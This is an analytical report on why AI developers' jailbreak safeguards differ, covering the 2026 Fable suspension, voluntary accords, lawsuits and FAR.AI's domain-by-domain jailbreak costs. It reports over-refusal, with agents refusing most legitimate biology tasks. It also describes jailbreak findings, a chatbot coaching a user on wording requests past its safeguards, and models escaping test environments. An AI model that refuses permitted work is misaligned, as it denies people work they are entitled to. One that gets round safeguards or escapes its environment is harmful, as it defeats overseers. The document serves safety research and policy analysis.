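- 9 June: Anthropic released both models. It had told the government about Fable's release several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- By 11 June: Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also said that every developer's frontier models worried him, according to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026).
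- 12 June: Officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.
- 26 June: The department let a set of trusted US organisations use Mythos again.
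- 30 June: The government lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source at the company told Axios the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An administration official said officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

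**How serious the jailbreak was.** Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

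Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling on the government to reverse the restrictions.

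The government didn't publish its evidence. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government had run its own tests. The official said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had found Anthropic's first fixes insufficient. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that takes several attempts to close.

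The government had a reasonable case for caution. Fable ran on a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a friendly team had found a way past them within two days. Even if this first gap exposed nothing new, a wider one would have given an attacker much more than the same gap in a weaker model. But that case concerns what might have come next. The public evidence on the reported finding itself supports Anthropic, and the technique was far from a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition.

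Amazon's report of the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being its main cause. The government already distrusted Anthropic, and the two had fallen out over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Officials were also alarmed that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

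The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that using software remotely over the internet isn't an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and says it's unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models.

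### What the government's action changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to have a team watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

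The dispute also led Anthropic to create a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. One criterion is how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on this criterion, because weaker models could do the same work.

Other companies were affected too. Axios reported in early July that OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 on hold during daily technical discussions about the release. In August the government and the leading developers agreed on a new voluntary framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rules weren't public. A company can't easily build safeguards to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

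A suspension can cost far more than any fine under the state laws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company earns $20 billion a year from its flagship model. Suspending the model for 19 days would cost about $1 billion in revenue. If the company thought such a suspension had a 5% chance of happening each year, its expected annual loss would be about $52 million, more than the $40 million that safeguards cost in the earlier example.

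But safeguards are worth buying for this reason only if they make a suspension less likely. If they lowered the chance from 5% to 3%, they would save about $21 million a year, and the company would do better to take the risk. Anthropic's experience suggests that the reduction may be small. Outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic, but the government still shut the model down.

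Officials also put the most pressure on a developer that already had strong safeguards. An administration official told Axios that they didn't see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. On that reasoning, a developer attracts officials' attention by building a very capable model, and a developer with a somewhat weaker model can leave it poorly protected. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini.

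FAR.AI tested Fable in mid-July, when the new classifier was already in place, so government pressure may have helped Fable in the cyber domain. But that pressure can't explain the overall result, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both released before the June dispute, withstood the same attacks. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, before the export controls existed.

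### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. According to Mascellino's account in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), each company should have four layers of control:

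1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

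The pledges had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

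The companies have four weeks to find auditors, and suitable ones are scarce. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage even for the Illinois audits, which start in 2028, because accounting firms may lack knowledge of AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers.

It is also unclear how much the accord covers jailbreaks. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls on the "alignment of models" that keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That wording seems to refer to models that break out of their test environments, as happened at three of the signatories in 2026. A model can stay inside its test environment and still give a patient user instructions for a weapon. The mention of biological and chemical risks could allow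 auditors to test jailbreaks, but the published commitments don't require such tests or define a passing result.

### Using the Minimal Standard in public procurement

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which covers known and easily discovered jailbreaks, could provide the missing benchmark. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments require the standard when they buy AI, use it to decide which models and domains need the most testing, and refer to it when they coordinate with other countries.

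As a procurement rule, the standard would measure what a model does under attack instead of what its developer has written down. A government could set it as a customer, without waiting for an industry-wide law. The test is also cheap enough for a government agency to run. Because the standard includes only defences that competitors already use, a company would struggle to argue that meeting it is impossible.

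Developers might block only the attacks on the list. FAR.AI has partly guarded against this by holding back some of its attacks, and it says it will raise the standard as attacks improve. Developers also change safeguards after release, so an agency would have to repeat the test during the contract. It would also need to check for over-refusal.

The larger difficulty is that governments choose AI suppliers for reasons other than jailbreak resistance. Herrera and Nolan report that after the dispute over military use, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This was the best-known US procurement decision about AI in 2026, and it went against a company whose model FAR.AI couldn't break. A jailbreak requirement would have some influence only if officials applied it even to suppliers they favoured.

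### Whether common rules can explain different results

The main objection to this view is that the same rules apply to all four companies that FAR.AI tested, so the rules alone can't explain why their models differ so much. All four signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code and the White House accord, though SpaceXAI signed the accord through its parent. All four are also large enough to face the main duties in the state laws if their models pass the computing threshold.

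Emmerson and colleagues graded companies on the four systemic risks in the EU's Code, using questions from 19 public benchmarks that they reworded and placed in simulated work settings. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic scored 85.7 out of 100, OpenAI 82.4, xAI 65.4 and Google 60.9. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scored 37.5, while Mistral, a French company that did sign, scored 9.4. These tests use weaker attacks than FAR.AI's, and the scores also reflect which models each company offers, but they provide no evidence that signing the Code makes a company's models safe.

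Defenders of the view can reply that the same rule doesn't put the same pressure on every company. Companies differ in how likely they are to attract official attention, how much they would lose, and what they expect governments to do next. In June, US officials cared mainly about the most capable model, so a developer that expected to build it had good reason to prepare. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent legal process, so it may also have expected stricter rules sooner than its competitors did.

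Developers also differ in how much of their business depends on their models, and this may explain their safeguards better than whether they plan to list their shares. A suspension of Claude or ChatGPT would threaten most of what Anthropic or OpenAI sells, while Google would still have its search engine and SpaceX its rockets. FAR.AI's results divide the four companies the same way, although with only four companies a random division would match one time in six. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Bove argues that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plan to list its shares, but SpaceX had already listed its shares and Grok still lacked strong safeguards.

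The EU can fine Google far more than Anthropic because the maximum fine depends on turnover, and Google's is much larger. If the size of the possible fine decided how much companies invest, Gemini should have been among the best protected models. Google may have given little weight to a penalty that the Commission couldn't impose until August 2026. If so, models that Google develops after that date are a fairer test of whether the law affects investment.

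Companies also differ in how they comply. The EU's Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and the state laws let it write its own framework. One company can respond by hiring more engineers, and another can hand the work to its legal department. The law then explains only part of the difference between them, because something inside each company determined its response.

The argument from exposure has the same problem. A company that depends on one model has more to lose from a government order, but also from unhappy customers, lawsuits and bad publicity. The division between the four companies fits all of these pressures equally well.

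## The view that customers, lawsuits and publicity decide

A developer with weak safeguards may lose customers, face lawsuits or attract bad publicity, whatever the law requires. Unlike rules that apply to every company, these pressures can be much stronger for some developers than for others. Developers sell to different customers, and victims' families have sued some of them far more often than others. Private pressure could therefore, in principle, explain why four companies under similar laws protect their models so differently.

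### What customers want from safeguards

A business that builds a chatbot into its product puts its name on the answers, so it has a reason to avoid a model that strangers can easily misuse. Some testing companies now cater to such buyers. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index partly to help decision-makers choose models. It launched the index alongside a list of risks AI models pose to businesses, which it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft and with support from 24 other organisations. These partners said they were most concerned about harms that almost everyone condemns, so the index covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) threats.

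Many of the partners sell AI models, data or security products, so their concerns may differ from those of an ordinary buyer. The index also shows only that its makers expect customers to care. A contract requiring jailbreak resistance, or a sale lost because a developer's model was too easy to jailbreak, would be much stronger evidence.

Most businesses have a more direct reason to worry about prompt injection than about jailbreaks. If a company's AI agent reads incoming email, an attacker could plant text that makes it leak data or send money. The company loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model elsewhere to get advice on weapons.

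Suppose a bank expects hijacked agents to cost it $2 million a year with one model and $1 million a year with another. It should be willing to pay up to $1 million more a year for the second model. If the second model is also ten times harder to jailbreak for weapons advice, the bank has no financial reason to pay extra for that.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern, because the model did very well against prompt injection but showed no comparable improvement against jailbreaks. But the results would look the same if prompt injection were easier to train against than jailbreaks.

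Customers also dislike refusals, and they notice them much sooner than they notice weak safeguards. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test in which AI agents had to judge whether a research task was acceptable, without carrying it out. In one setup with GPT-5.5, 60% of the legitimate tasks ended in a refusal, and a filter outside the model caused two-thirds of these refusals. Many of the tasks contained words such as "pathogen" that were likely to set off a safeguard.

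A biotechnology company would discover on the first day of a trial that a model refuses permitted questions, but it might use a poorly protected model for years without any sign of trouble. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the permitted questions that cautious models refuse are mostly close to dangerous knowledge. Developers would therefore lose sales mainly among specialists, who press them to loosen their filters.

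A developer can sometimes serve these customers without sacrificing safety. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the disguised hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, whichever agent software it ran in. No other model in the test did both. The test didn't cover universal jailbreaks.

### Lawsuits that blame a chatbot for an attack

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Florida authorities say that ChatGPT gave the suspect information about timing, location and weapons (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The suspect has pleaded not guilty to murder. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says that the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online and didn't encourage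 harm.

This account doesn't involve a jailbreak. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built a system to alert someone when police may need to investigate a user. If Joshi wins, developers will have more reason to monitor conversations and report dangerous users, but not necessarily to make their models harder to jailbreak.

The suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are more relevant. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them children. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025, but that she opened another. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to word requests to get around its safeguards. If the evidence confirms this, the plaintiffs can argue that the safeguards failed against a very basic trick.

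Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. By early September 2026, the company faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026).

Lawsuits can hurt a developer long before a verdict. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. The logs are due to be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. A developer that expects a court to make its chatbot's worst conversations public has a reason to prevent them, even if it expects to win the case.

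### What a court would have to find

The Florida cases had not got past preliminary arguments by October. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI later sought to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

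To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show three things:

- The developer had a duty to take care to protect people whom its users might attack.
- It didn't take reasonable care.
- That failure caused the harm, even though the attacker chose to commit the crime and might have found the same information elsewhere.

A plaintiff can also claim that the chatbot was defective. Product liability law generally applies only to products, so the court must first decide whether a chatbot is one (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*).

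The best-known ruling on that question came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking to a companion chatbot. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that the app could count as a product and that the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot was defective or caused the death.

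Whether a developer took reasonable care depends partly on what better safeguards would have cost. American lawyers often express this with a formula from a 1947 case about a loose barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss. When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability.

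Suppose a classifier costs $10 million a year and an attack would cause $5 billion of harm. If the classifier lowers the annual chance of an attack by one percentage point, the expected harm it prevents (P × L) is $50 million a year, so leaving it out is negligent. It isn't negligent if the reduction is only a tenth of a point, because P × L is then $5 million. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so both sides in a lawsuit could find experts to support them.

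The cost of stronger defences is easier to establish, and the fact that strong classifiers have become much cheaper to run helps plaintiffs. A plaintiff could also point out that competitors already use similar defences, and that FAR.AI broke the defendant's model with cheap, well-known methods.

So far, though, lawsuits don't explain which companies have strong safeguards. Google was a defendant in *Garcia*, and the judge let claims against it proceed more than a year before FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini. Google may have responded by working on suicide prevention instead, since the case was about a suicide. OpenAI faces far more suits, but many came after GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

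Fear of lawsuits can also make a company less willing to learn about its flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a developer's written record of its risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer may therefore prefer not to answer a jailbreak report. They also mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after public criticism. This suggests OpenAI takes the threat of liability seriously, but a company can respond to that threat by lobbying as well as by improving its safeguards.

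### Insurance

Insurers could reward safety by charging lower premiums to companies with better safeguards. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this would encourage companies to adopt risk controls and help make those controls industry standards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, proposes that insurers require such controls before granting full cover, as they already do for cyberattacks.

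Many insurers are instead refusing to cover AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. The regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. An insurer that excludes every kind of AI damage gives its customers no discount for choosing a well-protected model. The exclusions could still help indirectly if businesses that bear their own losses choose models more carefully.

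Insurance also works poorly for the largest risks. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

Even a company that promises unlimited compensation can pay only what it has. If a developer worth $50 billion contributed to an attack that caused $500 billion of harm, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It makes the threat of lawsuits weakest for the kind of catastrophe that CBRNE safeguards are meant to prevent.

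### Rankings and bad publicity

A public ranking lets people who can't test models themselves see which ones are poorly protected. Journalists can name the companies at the bottom, and competitors can use the results in their advertising. A developer pays nothing to be ranked, and it can't opt out if testers can buy access to its model.

SpaceXAI, which came last in FAR.AI's test, clearly values good results. It publicised LatchBio's findings about Grok 4.6 and described outside evaluations as a complement to its own. LatchBio had also tested earlier versions of the model and found the later one significantly better at telling hazardous research from routine work. SpaceXAI therefore improved the model between tests, but the results don't show whether bad publicity, private feedback or ordinary development was responsible.

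SpaceXAI loosened Grok 4.7's biology filters in the autumn, after FAR.AI published its ranking. A company mainly worried about its reputation for safety would be unlikely to do that, so the change is some evidence against the effect of publicity.

Publicity also gives companies a reason to be selective about the results they present. Rankings disagree so much that a developer with weak results on one can often advertise better results on another. A developer gains little from fixing a universal jailbreak if few customers know what one is and its model scores well on simpler tests.

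### What happened when outsiders tested GPT-6.2 Astra

Private testing before release can reveal problems that a public ranking would miss. The clearest recent example is SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the unreleased model |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
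| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

OpenAI provided several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Some had the full safeguards of the public product. One had its biological classifiers switched off, so any refusals came from the model itself. Another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards of either kind.

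In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request before release, even with their classifiers off. The first GPT-6.2 Astra variant without classifiers refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky than direct help, but warned that a user could still apply the advice to a dangerous sequence.

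The missing refusals mattered because the model could do the task. The variant with no safeguards scored 69.8% on the test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused every request with its classifiers off.

Ordinary users were never exposed to this flaw directly, because every variant with full safeguards blocked all the requests throughout the assessment. But an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model itself. OpenAI can also switch the classifiers off for trusted customers, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main safeguard.

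Someone who tested only the finished product with these requests would have seen a perfect score. SecureBio found the flaw because OpenAI had given it a version with one layer removed. This kind of outside testing depends on the developer's cooperation, while a ranking like FAR.AI's doesn't.

The case is good evidence that outside testers can change a model before release, but weaker evidence that they can push a reluctant company to act, because OpenAI had invited SecureBio to test the model. It had done the same for GPT-6 Astra and, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might also have found the flaw itself, since it says it retests models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks before release.

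OpenAI has the best-documented record of early access among the four companies. It has used SecureBio and FAR.AI for testing before release. Davies said that the UK AI Security Institute had helped OpenAI find and fix vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and had helped Anthropic do the same for its classifiers. He named only those two companies, so his account doesn't show whether the other two keep testers out.

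Judging by the Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment, which cover more than early access, none of the companies is very open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, a grade whose description includes "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

### Why researchers struggle to report jailbreaks

Most people who find jailbreaks have no special relationship with a developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to AI companies, argue that these people have no reliable and safe way to pass on what they find.

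Even looking for a jailbreak carries legal risk. Testing a model for dangerous answers violates most developers' terms of use. Software companies often promise not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws in good faith, but many exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, so the promise may not cover them.

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak has several poor options. Publishing the jailbreak could help criminals before the developer fixes it. An email to a general address may go unanswered, as Barton-Cooper's report to xAI did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to contact people they knew inside the companies, which most researchers can't do.

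OpenAI and Anthropic pay for CBRN jailbreaks, but their non-disclosure agreements are very broad. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it permits disclosure. It is also unclear whether the agreements let a researcher warn another company whose model may have the same weakness. This is a serious gap, because jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are among the most dangerous.

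Developers have a good reason to require secrecy until they have fixed a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but argue that permanent secrecy protects the companies' reputations more than it protects the public. It also weakens the pressure that publicity could put on companies, especially those with the best reporting programmes. Their bounty agreements forbid researchers to discuss what they find, whereas a researcher who breaks Grok hasn't signed such an agreement.

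Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks works differently. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that government pressure led to this programme, pressure from ordinary customers and critics had not been enough.

They want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert if a developer dismisses a finding. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company at once and set a deadline for fixes before publication.

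Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is still at an early stage and depends on developers being willing to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks each model has had and how long the developer took to fix them. Customers, insurers and courts could then compare how companies respond to known flaws, which a single test of their models can't measure.

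## Choice or technical difficulty: what uneven protection within one company shows

The explanations so far mostly assume that Google and SpaceXAI could have protected their models better if they had wanted to or been forced to. A rival explanation is that some defences are harder to build than others, so a company can try hard and still get weak results. Companies differ in money, staff and experience, so comparing them can't settle this. Comparing one company's protections against different kinds of harm removes most of those differences.

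### Results by type of harm

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 fell to FAR.AI's attacks in four of the five domains, but not in biology. Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak in each domain, with and without a cheap first screen of each attack:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
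|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

With screening, jailbreaking Grok cost at least 69 times as much in biology as in any other domain, and jailbreaking Gemini cost at least 24 times as much. The order of the other four domains is less informative because it depends on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average cost of $24 for Grok in cyber. If FAR.AI spent about equally on each domain, that average implies roughly 30 universal cyber jailbreaks among the 1,000 random attacks, compared with none in biology.

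Some attacks worked in several domains, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the widest-ranging worked in four. No attack was universal in biology against either model, so one that worked in four domains must have worked in every domain except biology. The model and the attack technique were the same each time, so the difference came either from the subject itself or from how the company had protected that subject.

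The contrast between biology and the other four domains grew from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. In biology, ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Scoring errors may account for a little of this, but they are unlikely to explain why FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both models in explosives and none in biology. Its automated scorer missed a third of real successes in biology, about six points more than the 27% it missed in explosives. FAR.AI found the explosives jailbreaks even though, at that miss rate, an attack that always worked would score about 73% on average, just under the 75% bar.

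Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute, who could adapt their attacks, found a similar contrast. They took five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a thirtyfold gap. The latest models from different providers differed only about tenfold. Davies attributed the gap within the model to companies' investment in blocking a narrow set of requests. He didn't say what the other requests were. If they included milder harms, such as insults, the developer may never have meant to protect against them as strongly.

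### Why some subjects may be harder to protect

A filter has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and this is easier in some subjects than in others. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of harmful requests, the share of harmless requests it also blocks is:

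1 − Φ(d − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell-shaped (normal) distribution that lies below x. In a subject with a clear line between safe and dangerous requests (d = 4), the filter blocks 0.9% of harmless requests. In a subject where the line is blurred (d = 2), it blocks 36%. A developer willing to block at most 1% of harmless requests would catch 95% of harmful ones in the clear subject but only 37% in the blurred one. Its defence would therefore be strong in the first subject and weak in the second, even if it tried equally hard in both.

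Gleave thinks biology has a comparatively clear line between harmless and dangerous requests. Growing bacteria in a dish is school biology, and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask how to turn anthrax into a weapon. Some research in between, such as work on antibiotic resistance, is dual-use, but specialists can mark out that area, as SecureBio's tiers show.

Legitimate and harmful questions are harder to tell apart in chemistry, because an attacker can learn a lot about production without asking about a weapon. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, calls chemistry one of the clearest places to study dual-use risk. The DualChem benchmark, which the AI data company Scale AI built with help from US government experts, tests whether a model will give answers that could support either legitimate research or harmful activity.

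Hacking is at least as hard to separate from legitimate work. Major cyber jailbreaks still turned up even though, according to Gleave, all the developers were working on cyber safeguards, with close attention from the US government. This is some of the best evidence for technical difficulty, because the companies had a strong motive to prevent these jailbreaks and still had trouble.

Work on biology safeguards also started earlier, which matters if safeguards take about a year to mature. A company that considered every threat equally serious but worked on them one at a time could easily have had strong safeguards only in biology by July 2026.

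### Where the dual-use explanation falls short

The difficulty of telling harmful requests from harmless ones doesn't seem to explain Gemini's and Grok's weak results. The outside experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests disagreed most about the chemistry and explosives requests, and largely agreed that the biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber requests were clearly aimed at misuse. Yet the two models were about as weak on radiological and nuclear requests as on chemical and explosive ones.

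The dual-use explanation fits radiological and nuclear requests least well. Few customers have an everyday reason to ask such questions, so a developer could block them broadly without annoying many people. Yet Grok answered seven of the 36 technical requests in this domain without any jailbreak when the testers asked up to ten times. Those seven were almost half of all the requests it answered this way.

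A developer could reply that a nuclear weapon needs materials that no chatbot can supply, so written instructions matter less. That may be a good reason to give the subject lower priority, but it doesn't show that the defence is hard to build.

FAR.AI also recorded how often each company's outer system blocked a plain request, with no jailbreak, before the model began to answer. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for technical requests and the second for openly harmful ones:

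| Domain | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% / 100% | 81% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 81% / 83% |
| Chemical | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 39% / 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% / 100% | 20% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 8% |
| Explosives | 100% / 100% | 6% / 11% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Cyber | 100% / 100% | 81% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Google had a filter that stopped nearly every harmful biology request before it reached Gemini, but almost nothing comparable in the other domains. Even inaccurate filters for those domains would probably have caught some plain requests, so a rate of zero suggests that Google never built them or never switched them on. Google may also have had checks on Gemini's answers, which these figures don't cover, but if so, FAR.AI's attacks got past them.

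Grok's results in chemistry fit the difficulty explanation better. SpaceXAI's system blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, so the company had evidently done some work on the subject, but chemistry was still Grok's easiest domain to break with screening. This looks like an attempt that fell short, perhaps because chemistry is hard, or because SpaceXAI started late or assigned too few people.

Chemistry also has the best publicly documented defence, the classifiers Anthropic described in January 2025. Google and SpaceXAI therefore had a published design for this subject about eighteen months before FAR.AI's test.

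### Requests that state a harmful purpose

Dual use does not justify answering someone who openly says they want to hurt people. Gleave illustrated the two halves of FAR.AI's test with a nerve agent. In a technical request, the user asks how to make the molecule without naming it, while in an openly harmful one, the user says they want to kill everyone in a cinema.

Without a jailbreak, none of the four models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests, even in ten attempts. The models were better at refusing these than requests that stated no harmful purpose, but a jailbreak removed most of that difference. Labenz noticed that jailbreaks succeeded at surprisingly similar rates on both kinds of request, and Gleave confirmed that FAR.AI saw no sign that stating a harmful purpose made a model much harder to jailbreak.

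This result counts somewhat against the technical difficulty explanation, because a stated wish to kill people should be among the easiest things for a classifier to learn to detect. But a jailbreak can hide that wish by disguising the text so that a filter can't read it, or by adding a false context that makes it look innocent.

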